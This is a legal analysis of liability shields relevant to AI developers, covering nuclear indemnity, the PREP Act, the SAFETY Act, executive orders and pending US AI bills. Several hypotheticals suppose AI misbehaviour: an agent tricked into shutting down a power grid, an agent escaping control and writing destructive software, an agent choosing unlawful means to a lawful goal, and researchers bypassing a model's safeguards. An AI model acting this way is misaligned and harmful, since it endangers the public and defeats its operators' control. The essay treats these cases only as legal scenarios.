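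That proposal treats Price-Anderson as more voluntary than it is. A company cannot run a commercial reactor without a federal license, and the Act requires licensees to carry insurance. Reactor owners did not adopt safety rules to earn the cap. A frontier developer needs no such license to train and sell a model. Unless the cap were worth a great deal, a careful company might accept certification while a reckless one did without it.

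Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making more of the nuclear system compulsory for AI. Frontier developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for the most serious AI accidents, up to a limit, and would have to insure against them. Insurers would then have a reason to study the risks and press developers to reduce them. This would work only if insurers could estimate those risks, and there have been almost no large AI accidents from which to estimate them. Insurers also had little experience of reactors in 1957 and could at first offer only $60 million of coverage, so the government promised another $500 million. The industry pool replaced that promise for large reactors years later.

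Kierans and colleagues cite Kapoor's objection that AI lacks the central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events of nuclear weapons. They reply that they are comparing AI to civilian power plants, not weapons. That answers only part of the objection. A reactor has a known location, a limited supply of fuel and radiation releases that instruments can measure, whereas a copy of an AI model can run anywhere and its failures range from a bad medical answer to a cyberattack. After Rocky Flats, lawyers spent decades arguing over what counted as a nuclear incident, and an "AI incident" would be harder to define.

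A pool would also be harder to fund. The 95 large reactors can raise about $15 billion at $158 million each. If five frontier developers had to raise the same amount, each would owe $3 billion, possibly in the same year that an accident had driven away their customers and investors. The developer that caused the accident might be unable to pay its share. But each company would have a strong reason to want its rivals to be careful, because a rival's mistake could cost it $3 billion.

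### What a government AI project would need

Private laboratories could one day build advanced AI for the government, much as the University of California helped to build nuclear weapons. But the testing law covers only radiation and Price-Anderson covers only nuclear incidents, so neither would protect a company that caused an ordinary AI accident while working on the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program to apply AI to science.

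To achieve the same result as the testing law, Congress would have to make the United States the sole defendant and decide which work qualified. That was fairly clear for bomb tests, because contractors did not carry them out for other customers, but it would be much less clear for a general-purpose model. If the law covered all "acts or omissions in developing" a model used in the project, a hospital patient injured by the commercial version might lose the right to sue the developer.

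The reasons Congress gave in 1984 would also fit AI developers poorly. Officials planned every nuclear test and the president approved it, but today's AI developers design their own models and sell them commercially. An AI project in which officials chose the training objectives, ran the safety tests and decided when to deploy would be more like the nuclear testing program. The courts would probably uphold the law in either case.

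Congress could add one sentence barring the government from using the discretionary-function exception in these cases, so that victims aren't left with nothing. The United States would then pay when the laboratory had been careless. Or Congress could create a compensation fund in the same law, as it did for workers at the weapons plants. Fixed payments would suit similar injuries, such as those from thousands of data thefts, better than dissimilar ones, such as those from burst boilers and wrong drug doses.

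Reproducing Price-Anderson for AI developers would take more legislation. Officials could already indemnify developers for defense work under Public Law 85-804, if they were willing to call the risks unusually hazardous. Congress would have to act to cap what victims could recover, or to require developers by law to carry insurance, contribute to a pool or waive their defenses.

It would also need to replace the incentive that full indemnity removes. The Energy Department's power to fine its nuclear contractors is the obvious model, but a nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed its management fee. Under the same rule, a nonprofit AI laboratory with a $5 million fee would risk at most $5 million in fines for a violation that led to a $1 billion accident.

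## Protection by official declaration: the PREP Act and the SAFETY Act

Congress protected nuclear contractors by describing their work in a statute. Two later laws let a cabinet secretary choose which products to protect, including products sold to the public. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) of 2005 covers vaccines, drugs and medical devices for health emergencies. The SAFETY Act of 2002 covers anti-terrorism technology. AI products can qualify under either law, but mostly when a company sells them for one of those purposes.

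### The health secretary's declaration

The PREP Act takes effect when the secretary of health and human services (HHS) publishes a declaration. The secretary must find that a disease or other threat to health is an emergency, or that there is a credible risk it will become one. The declaration lists the products it protects, known as covered countermeasures, and the diseases, dates and places for which it protects them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 247d–6d*, no court may review the secretary's decision, and a later amendment cannot remove protection for products that people have already used.

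The declaration protects the United States, manufacturers and distributors of countermeasures, the people who run vaccination and similar programs, and the health workers who give patients the products. They are "immune from suit and liability" for any loss that results from the use of a countermeasure. "Loss" includes death, physical and emotional injury, fear of future illness, and property damage, including lost business. The immunity applies whether the mistake happened in design, testing, manufacture or marketing. Unlike section 707 of the Defense Production Act, this text clearly bars injury claims.

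The COVID-19 declaration took effect on February 4, 2020. The public health emergency ended on May 11, 2023, but HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended the protection to December 31, 2029, because COVID-19 could cause another emergency. The declaration covers vaccines, drugs, tests and other devices. Some of these products, including licensed vaccines and devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared, are covered without any link to a federal contract.

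A declaration can also be very narrow. In May 2026, after an outbreak of Andes virus on a cruise ship, HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026) covered a single antiviral drug, favipiravir, for voluntary use by people who might have caught the virus on the ship and by their close contacts. The declaration ran only until July 18, with an extra month for disposing of supplies.

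HHS is separately ending its COVID-19 emergency use declarations, which let companies distribute unapproved medical products. The declarations end on December 26, 2026 for devices and on June 29, 2027 for drugs and biological products, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). A device maker that relied on an emergency authorization will generally need FDA approval or clearance to keep its PREP Act protection for sales after the device declarations end.

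### The exception for willful misconduct

The PREP Act allows injury suits only when willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff must show that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm would very probably outweigh the benefit. The Act makes this harder to prove than recklessness and requires "clear and convincing" evidence. Suppose a manufacturer learns that a batch of vaccine may be contaminated and ships it anyway, hoping it is safe. That may well be reckless, but a wrongful purpose would be hard to prove.

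The plaintiff must also sue in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and file medical records along with a sworn statement from a doctor who did not treat the patient. The plaintiff cannot demand the company's documents until the court has ruled on any motion to dismiss, and must wait longer if the company appeals the ruling. The company may appeal immediately if the court rejects its claim of immunity, a right the Supreme Court refused to give GEO Group.

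Another rule makes many suits depend on federal enforcement. If federal health law regulates a manufacturer's act, the act counts as willful misconduct only if federal officials have brought an enforcement action and obtained a penalty, a recall or a similar remedy. A family with strong evidence can therefore lose because officials decided against enforcement.

The parents of a 14-year-old girl who died after a COVID-19 vaccination sued Pfizer, federal officials and a pediatrician's office, and a single judge dismissed the case. In summer 2026 the D.C. Circuit revived their willful-misconduct claims because the PREP Act requires three judges to hear a motion to dismiss such claims (Mealey's, *D.C. Circuit Vacates COVID Vaccine PREP Act Suit Dismissal As Violating Act*, 2026). The parents are entitled to a new hearing before three judges, who could still dismiss the claims.

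### How far the immunity reaches

Courts have applied the immunity well beyond ordinary negligence claims. In *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education* (2025), a medical provider working with a school had given a 14-year-old boy a COVID-19 vaccine against his and his mother's wishes. The Supreme Court of North Carolina held that the PREP Act barred their claim for battery, the tort of unlawful physical contact, but not their claims under the state constitution. That exception would rarely help someone suing an AI developer, because constitutional rights mostly restrict governments and those acting for them.

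On July 23, 2026, the Tenth Circuit (2026) held that the PREP Act barred a claim for breach of contract. Brianne Dressen had joined a trial of AstraZeneca's vaccine in 2020, after signing a consent form in which the company promised to pay for treating research injuries. She said the vaccine injured her and sued for breach of that promise. The trial judge had let the claim proceed. Reed Smith's *Tenth Circuit Holds That PREP Act Preempts Vaccine Breach of Contract Claim*, written from the defense side, describes the trial judge's ruling as the only one in the country to allow any theory of liability against a vaccine manufacturer. After *Dressen*, people who test a product covered by the Act may be unable to enforce a company's written promise to pay for their injuries.

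Texas met the same obstacle when it sued Pfizer under the state's consumer-protection law, alleging that the company had exaggerated how well its vaccine worked. A federal judge dismissed the suit, *Texas v. Pfizer*, on December 30, 2024, partly because of the PREP Act. Texas appealed to the Fifth Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in a June 2025 brief that the immunity covers claims about marketing and promotion. If that view prevails, a state may be unable to penalize misleading advertising for a covered product, even though such a case doesn't require proof of physical injury.

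### What injured people receive instead

Congress paired the immunity with the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which covers medical costs and lost income and pays death benefits. It does not cover pain and suffering or legal fees. Applicants generally must apply within one year of receiving the product. They must also show with "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused a serious injury, unless the link is presumed under an official table.

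Few applicants succeed. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), from the HHS agency that runs the program, gives these totals as of June 1, 2026:

| | All claims since fiscal year 2010 | COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 14,760 | 14,152 |
| Decided | 8,004 | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 149 | 109 |
| Paid | 90 | 60 |
| Denied for missing medical records | 3,081 | 2,944 |
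| Denied for missing the deadline | 2,673 | 2,633 |
| Denied for lack of proof or of a covered injury | 1,682 | 1,457 |
| Denied because the product was not covered or not specified | 419 | 264 |

The program found fewer than 2% of decided claims eligible. Many denials may have been correct, because people often fall ill after a vaccination for unrelated reasons. But almost three-quarters of the denials were for missing records or late filing. Of the claims decided on the proof or on whether there was a covered injury, about 8% succeeded. A lawyer could help with records and deadlines, but the program does not pay for one.

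The program's total payments have been small. By June 2024 it had paid nearly $6.5 million, including about $419,000 for injuries from COVID-19 products, according to MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024). Individual awards can be tiny because the program only covers costs that insurance and other benefits do not. A table from HRSA (2025) includes an award of $30.93 for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, after a 2009 flu vaccine.

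People injured by most routine childhood vaccines have a better option. They can bring claims in a specialized federal court, have three years from their first symptoms to file, and can recover their lawyers' fees and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. CBS News' *Why the COVID vaccine isn't part of an injury compensation court* explains why COVID-19 vaccines are outside that system. Equally serious injuries could therefore lead to very different compensation, depending on which vaccine caused them.

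### The swine flu program of 1976

The government had earlier protected vaccine makers without limiting injured people to a program like the CICP. In 1976, after swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix, President Ford proposed vaccinating the whole country, but insurers would not cover the manufacturers. Congress made the United States the only defendant, as it later did for atomic tests. Claimants could still use any theory that state law allowed against the manufacturer, including strict liability, and the government could not use the discretionary-function exception to defend the acts of manufacturers and other participants.

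About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the program that December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. The pandemic never came. More than 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid roughly $90 million, a little over $2 per person vaccinated.

The swine flu law also kept some pressure on manufacturers by letting the government recover its costs from those that had been negligent. The PREP Act has no similar rule. Both laws give companies much the same protection from suits by injured people, so the need to supply vaccines does not explain why victims receive so much less under the PREP Act. The cost to the government might explain it, since claims over a vaccine that harmed many people could reach billions of dollars.

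### An AI diagnostic tool

Software can be a covered countermeasure under the PREP Act only if it is a medical device with the right FDA status, which usually means approval, clearance, an emergency authorization or permission for research use. A declaration cannot make an ordinary chatbot a countermeasure merely because doctors find it useful.

Suppose a company sells FDA-cleared software that reads chest scans for signs of COVID-19. The software misses the disease in one patient, who goes home untreated and suffers $1 million of lasting lung damage. The declaration covers cleared devices for diagnosing COVID-19 until the end of 2029, so the patient probably cannot sue the developer, even if it trained the software carelessly on scans from a single hospital. The patient would also have trouble getting compensation from the CICP, which pays for injuries that a countermeasure directly caused.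 The program's rules exclude injuries from the disease itself, and here the lung damage came from COVID-19 that went untreated because the software missed it.

The patient would have a stronger case if the hospital had used the software to look for lung cancer, because the immunity applies only when someone uses a product for a disease or threat that the declaration names. But the Act presumes that any use while the declaration is in effect was for that purpose, so the patient would need records showing why the doctor ordered the scan.

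### A general model used in drug design

The developer of a general-purpose model that helps scientists design a vaccine may be immune under the PREP Act, even though the model itself is not a countermeasure. The Act defines "manufacturer" to include anyone who supplies a "service" or "research tool" used in designing, testing or making a countermeasure. Suppose a drug company pays for access to a frontier model, and the model mistakenly recommends an ingredient that is toxic to some people. If a declaration covers the finished vaccine, the people it injures cannot sue the drug company or the AI developer without proof of willful misconduct.

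The developer would get this protection much more easily than a defense under *Boyle*, because it would not need a government contract and no official would have to look at the model or hear about its known flaws. The best justification for this is that the FDA reviews the vaccine itself. Clinical trials can reveal a toxic ingredient whether a chemist or a model suggested it, though they may miss a rare reaction.

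The immunity should not cover other accidents in the same project. If the model leaks the medical records of trial volunteers, their loss does not come from taking the vaccine. The Act mentions losses related to "design" and "development", which the developer might cite, but those words describe the kinds of mistakes that can lead to a loss from a countermeasure's use. HHS interprets the immunity as covering injuries from giving people the product or from conditions where they receive it. A court that followed that reading would let the volunteers sue.

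The developer would also remain liable in the ordinary way if someone used its model to help make a dangerous virus, because people who caught the virus would be suing over the disease rather than a product for treating or preventing it. The company could therefore face claims for helping to cause the outbreak even if it were immune from claims over its help in designing the vaccine.

Coverage is less clear when a chatbot advises the public. If a consumer chatbot tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a COVID-19 drug, its developer does not obviously fit any category of covered person. But if a state health department uses the chatbot to run its vaccination program, the developer has a plausible claim to be a "program planner", because the definition includes people who supply scientific advice for such a program.

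### Antiterrorism technology

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies feared that victims of another attack would sue the makers of security products that failed to stop it. Congress responded in 2002 with the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act, or SAFETY Act. It covers products, services and software designed, modified or bought specifically to prevent terrorism or limit its harm. A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which can give two levels of protection.

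Under designation, the lower level of protection, DHS sets how much liability insurance the seller must carry, and the seller's liability cannot exceed that amount. Victims must sue in federal court and cannot recover punitive damages. The criteria for designation in the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2023) include how well the technology works and what scientific studies show about it. DHS also considers whether the seller would be likely to withhold the technology without protection.

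For certification, the higher level, DHS reviews the design more closely and decides whether the technology will perform as intended, match its specifications and be safe. If DHS certifies the technology, a court must presume that the contractor defense from *Boyle* applies, even if the customer was a private stadium. A victim can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it gave DHS information.

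Certification may also protect sellers from later changes in the contractor defense. Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015) describes DHS's view that Congress adopted *Boyle* in a "static" form so that sellers would know what protection they had. If so, the Supreme Court's narrower reading of *Boyle* in *Hencely* would not apply to a certified product. A court could disagree, but Congress wrote a separate test for overcoming the presumption.

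Suppose a terrorist carries a bomb past an AI scanner at a stadium and causes $300 million of harm. DHS had required the scanner's seller to carry $50 million of insurance. If the seller holds only a designation, the victims can recover at most $50 million from it. If the seller holds a certification and was honest with DHS, they will probably recover nothing from it.

The protection can extend to companies that never applied for it. CLM, a trade group for insurance-claims professionals, notes that victims can bring the Act's special claim only against the seller, not against buyers or the seller's suppliers. A frontier developer whose model runs inside a designated scanner could therefore avoid liability for an attack without showing DHS how it tested the model.

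### The Las Vegas shooting

The SAFETY Act protects a seller only if the secretary of homeland security determines that the event was an act of terrorism. The best-known dispute over it followed the shooting in Las Vegas on October 1, 2017, when a gunman firing from the Mandalay Bay hotel killed 58 people at a music festival. More than 4,400 claimants sued the hotel's owner, MGM.

MGM had hired Contemporary Services Corporation (CSC), a company with SAFETY Act protection, to provide security at the festival. On July 13, 2018, MGM sued the victims in federal court, asking for a ruling that it was not liable, as Pashkoff recounts in *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism* (2018). MGM argued that the victims' claims concerned festival security and that the Act allowed such claims only against the seller, CSC. MGM's spokeswoman suggested that the lawsuits would ultimately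 help the victims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors, claiming a Sept. 11-era terrorism law* (2018).

The argument had two weaknesses. First, many of the complaints also concerned MGM's own hotel, where the gunman had brought in his weapons, while CSC worked at the festival. Second, DHS had not found that the shooting was an act of terrorism. MGM called the shooting "mass violence" in its complaint, but ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting* notes that this is not a legal term. Brian Finch, a lawyer interviewed for that article, called the case the first test of the Act and thought MGM was interpreting it far too broadly.

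No court ruled on MGM's theory, because MGM settled for up to $800 million. *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, by MGM's lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson, says the agreement resolved virtually all the claims. The size of the settlement suggests that MGM did not expect the Act to end the litigation, although it may also have wanted to stop the bad publicity it was getting for suing survivors.

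### AI products with SAFETY Act awards

Some AI security companies already have this protection. Evolv Technologies and ZeroEyes have both announced SAFETY Act designations. Evolv sells AI weapons scanners to schools and stadiums, and ZeroEyes makes software that looks for guns in camera footage. These are specialized products with an obvious use against attackers.

An award does not prove that a product works as well as its seller claims. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, accused Evolv of misleading schools about its scanners' ability to find weapons and ignore harmless objects. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The SAFETY Act could limit Evolv's liability for the stabbing only if the attack qualified as terrorism, so the victim could sue under ordinary tort law.

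An AI seller that updates its product often could lose its protection. Under DHS's rules, a seller can lose its designation if it makes a change that significantly reduces the technology's safety or effectiveness. Suppose DHS reviews a scanner that misses 1 gun in 100, and an update makes it miss 5 in 100. After an attack, the victims could argue that the designation no longer applied, but they would need the developer's test results to prove it.

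A frontier developer would have trouble getting an award for its general-purpose model. It designed the model for many customers, not specifically to fight terrorism, and already sells it without this protection. A version modified to search intelligence reports for planned attacks would have a much better chance.

### Terrorist misuse and loss of control

Suppose DHS certifies that modified version, and terrorists then use the developer's public chatbot to plan a bombing. The developer could not rely on the certification, because the Act covers claims from an attack only when someone had deployed the protected technology to defend against that attack or respond to it. Here the terrorists used a different version to plan the attack.

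The answer changes if terrorists turn the protected system against the people it was guarding. Suppose a power company uses a certified AI agent to defend its network, and terrorists trick the agent into shutting down the grid. The developer would have a good claim to protection because the company had deployed the agent in defense against such an attack, even if the developer had carelessly left in the weakness they exploited. The victims would have a stronger case if they could show that the developer knew about the weakness and deliberately hid it from DHS.

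Loss of control means an AI system takes actions its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. If the certified agent shut down the grid on its own, with no attacker involved, the SAFETY Act would probably not apply. The Act covers acts of terrorism, which must be unlawful and must use weapons or other methods "designed or intended" to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. An unintended malfunction does not fit that definition well.

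The secretary might still try to call such an event terrorism, especially if the agent had written destructive software to achieve its goal. A developer could argue that the software was a method designed to cause loss, and that the definition does not mention a human attacker. A court would then have to decide whether a machine can act unlawfully. Even if the developer won that argument, it would still have to show that someone had deployed its technology in defense against the event, and an agent that caused the event would hardly qualify.

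The agent could also malfunction during a real terrorist attack and make the blackout worse. The victims' claims would then relate to terrorism, so the developer would probably keep its protection. It could therefore owe nothing for a mistake that could have cost it $200 million if there had been no attack.

### The case for protection and its costs

The argument for both laws is that without these laws, companies will withhold products the public badly needs. *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) describes the PREP Act's purpose as encouraging the rapid development and use of medical countermeasures. *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026) gives a similar purpose for the SAFETY Act. The insurers' refusal in 1976 is good evidence that the problem can be real.

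The argument is strongest when nobody can estimate the risk in advance. Suppose a new vaccine seriously injures 1 person in 100,000, at an average cost of $1 million per injury. The manufacturer can cover the expected cost by adding $10 to the price of each dose. If the rate were 1 in 5,000, it would have to add $200. A company that has to set a price before it knows the rate may decide not to sell the vaccine, even if the disease is killing thousands of people.

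That argument supports limiting the manufacturer's risk, but the government can do that and still compensate injured people itself, as it did for swine flu. Vaccinated people also help protect others from infection, so it seems fair for the public to compensate the few who are hurt. The SAFETY Act creates no compensation fund, so victims of a catastrophic attack would have to hope that Congress set one up afterward, as it did after September 11.

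How immunity affects the care developers take depends on how well official oversight replaces the threat of lawsuits. The FDA reviews vaccines and cleared devices, but it may miss problems that a company could have found. An immune developer has little financial reason to look for those problems unless the FDA requires it or the developer fears losing customers.

The supply argument is also weaker for frontier models than it was for vaccines, because developers already sell general-purpose models to businesses and government agencies without either kind of protection. A developer might still refuse to build a special tool for detecting engineered viruses or protecting the power grid without protection, if it could earn $10 million and be sued for billions. DHS can consider whether the seller would withhold such a tool without protection. The PREP Act requires the health secretary to consider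 the desirability of encouraging a product, but not to find that its supplier would have refused to provide it.

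## Bills and orders on AI developers' liability in the race with China

Congress has protected the makers of vaccines and antiterrorism products from many tort suits, but it has passed nothing similar for AI in general. The official documents about the AI race with China give little support to the argument, which a frontier developer might make, that developers don't need such a law because state juries should not slow down a race the government says the country must win. Most of the AI bills in Congress would leave injured people's claims alone or make them easier to win.

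### The race in official documents

The White House published *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's account of the policy, calls the plan "explicitly deregulatory". The plan promised to remove "red tape and onerous regulation" and relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily on security. Its recommendation on liability was that the Federal Trade Commission review its earlier investigations for legal theories that burdened AI innovation too heavily. This review could spare a company a federal investigation, but it does not affect lawsuits by people the company has injured.

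In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The order provides for partnerships with private companies but gives them no immunity or indemnity. The comparison gives them no legal protection either, since the nuclear weapons contractors got theirs from contracts and statutes.

An executive order of December 11, 2025, declared a policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with that policy. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the order does not address liability for harm caused by AI products.

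The White House came closest to endorsing a liability shield in its March 2026 recommendations to Congress. According to The Fulcrum's summary, it recommended that developers not be held responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and that Congress avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. Congress has not enacted either recommendation.

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, created a voluntary process for the government to examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to seek a license before sharing two models with any foreign national. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Spencer Fane argues that the threat of criminal penalties made the voluntary system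 coercive in practice. An order to withhold a model would still be a poor basis for a *Yearsley* defense, because it does not direct the developer to build the model carelessly.

By autumn, officials were presenting tort law as their alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that holding AI's creators liable for their products is the best way to keep AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, takes the same view, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). A developer arguing in court that tort suits obstruct federal AI policy would have to explain these statements.

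### Why an executive order cannot end a tort suit

Federal law displaces state law, but the president cannot make federal law alone. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with an international court's ruling on foreign prisoners, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that his memorandum did not bind Texas because neither Congress nor a treaty had given him that power. An order that declared AI developers immune from negligence suits would face the same objection. The Court's decision in *Hencely* would also weigh against such an order, because it held that a contractor needs more than a wartime setting to escape state law.

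A developer could cite *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Supreme Court let presidential agreements with foreign governments displace a California law on Holocaust-era insurance. But a policy of outcompeting China is not such an agreement, and a suit over a burst boiler does not interfere directly with diplomacy, as the California law did.

Federal agencies can sometimes displace state law if Congress has given them the power to make binding rules, but a decision not to regulate normally doesn't displace it. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously let a widower sue over an unguarded motorboat propeller, even though the Coast Guard had decided not to require propeller guards. The Court reasoned that declining to require a safety device is different from deciding that no state may require one. The same reasoning applies to a federal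 policy of minimal AI regulation.

Even mandatory federal approval may not block state tort claims. Diana Levine lost her forearm after being injected with a drug whose warning label the FDA had approved. The agency had asserted that its approval overrode state tort claims, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let her keep her verdict. Medtronic won the heart-catheter case because Congress had written a preemption clause for medical devices. The June 2026 order has no such statute behind it, and a developer can take part in a voluntary review and still obey state negligence law.

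### How government testing could help at trial

A government test can still be useful evidence of reasonable care. Before the export controls, Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models. To get its models back, Anthropic added a filter that blocked this method more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, called the filter "extraordinarily strong", according to Spencer Fane.

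Suppose a thief later uses that method to get past the filter and steals $1 million. Anthropic could show the jury that it had fixed most of the weakness after the researchers found it, and that government experts had checked the result. That would be good evidence that it was careful, and even better evidence against punitive damages. The victim could answer that a 99% success rate still lets through 100 of every 10,000 attempts, and that a cheap second check would have stopped most of those. The test would be nearly irrelevant to a claim that the same model had recommended a dangerous drug dose.

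Some states give official approval more weight. In Texas, for example, a manufacturer gets a rebuttable presumption of no liability if its product complied with a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question or went through federal premarket approval. A voluntary review would not easily satisfy either test.

Testing can also help the plaintiff. If federal evaluators warned the developer about a flaw and the developer released the model anyway, it would struggle to argue that the injury was unforeseeable. The June order calls for classified benchmarks, so the government might refuse to let either side show the jury the results.

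### The bills and how far they have gone

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The table covers the proposals most relevant to developers' liability.

| Proposal | Effect on injury claims against developers | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Bars some claims over errors when professionals use AI | Senate bill from June 2025; not law |
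| Dean Ball's certification scheme | Bars claims over users' misuse of certified developers' models | Policy paper from 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Unclear; would override some state laws | Draft for lawmakers; Anthropic has promised changes |
| Great American AI Act | Preserves them | Discussion draft from June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Leaves stronger state laws in place | House bill from July 2026, since revised; not law |
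| AI LEAD Act | Adds a federal product liability claim | Senate bill from September 2025; sent to the Judiciary Committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Adds liability for models' unintended actions | Discussion draft |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Adds liability for hacking by AI agents | Senate bill from October 2026; not law |
| CLAIM Act | Adds liability even for careful developers | Discussion draft from October 2026 |

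### Proposals to limit liability

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Congress, contains the clearest liability shield. The bill would make developers immune from civil liability for errors their products generate when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses those products to serve a client. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield with a transparency requirement.

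In return, the developer would have to publish the specification that sets out how the model should behave and a model card that describes the model's training data, test results and limitations. It would lose the immunity for recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

Under the bill, if a patient is harmed because a doctor followed a model's advice on a drug dose, the patient could sue only the doctor, even if the developer was careless, as long as the developer had published the required documents. The bill would protect developers much less in military work, because an intelligence analyst or a drone operator does not ordinarily have a client in the way a doctor has a patient.

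*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a broader exchange. Government-authorized private bodies would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers could not be sued in tort over their customers' misuse of their models, though civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. The scheme covers software, not drones, robots or self-driving cars.

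Under Ball's scheme, a hospital hit by ransomware could sue the criminal who used a certified developer's model to write it, but not the developer. If the model attacked the hospital without any user asking it to, the hospital should still be able to sue the developer, because the attack would not be customer misuse. This distinction would be hard to apply when a user gives an AI agent a lawful goal and the agent chooses an unlawful way to reach it.

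Supporters of these exchanges think immunity can produce better information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) explains that companies may be more open about their practices if their disclosures cannot be used against them in court. That is a reasonable answer to Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages companies from investigating their own models. But it is at least as good a reason to protect the disclosures, for example by keeping them out of evidence, as it is to end the claims.

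Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the bill applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that it would override some state laws and that Anthropic called the wording of this provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

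A clause meant to override state AI regulations could accidentally end some injured people's tort claims, depending on its wording. The medical device statute displaces state "requirements", and the Supreme Court read that word to include the duties that tort law imposes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that raises the same question by combining a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws.

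The Great American AI Act shows how to avoid that accident. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft in June 2026. It would suspend for three years state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but it expressly preserves common law remedies, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that these remedies include product liability claims.

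The draft gives immunity only to the private organizations that would audit large developers. If an auditor carelessly approved a dangerous model, the model's victims could sue the developer but not the auditor. This would hurt them most if the developer were bankrupt. The audit could also help the developer at trial, as a government test could.

State legislatures have looked at similar audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that Virginia considered licensing private verifiers this year but enacted only a study of the idea. The study does not protect any developer from lawsuits.

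### Proposals to preserve or extend liability

The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI developers in federal court for defective designs, missing warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A plaintiff claiming a defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident, without proof of a specific flaw, which would help people who cannot examine a model's training.

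Leake & Andersson explain that the developer of an unreasonably dangerous product would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care". The exception is harm caused by someone else's substantial modification of the system. If an agency fine-tuned a model so heavily that it stopped refusing dangerous requests, and one of the model's answers injured someone, the developer could blame the agency's changes. The victim might then face the government's own immunity.

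The bill would override only conflicting state law and let states adopt stronger protections. It would apply to suits filed after its enactment even if the harm occurred earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*.

The SAFE AI Act goes further on accidents with no human wrongdoer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that its draft text would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The draft would also place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. The sponsors are Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy (a Republican) and Don Beyer. When they released an earlier outline on November 19, Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release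 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

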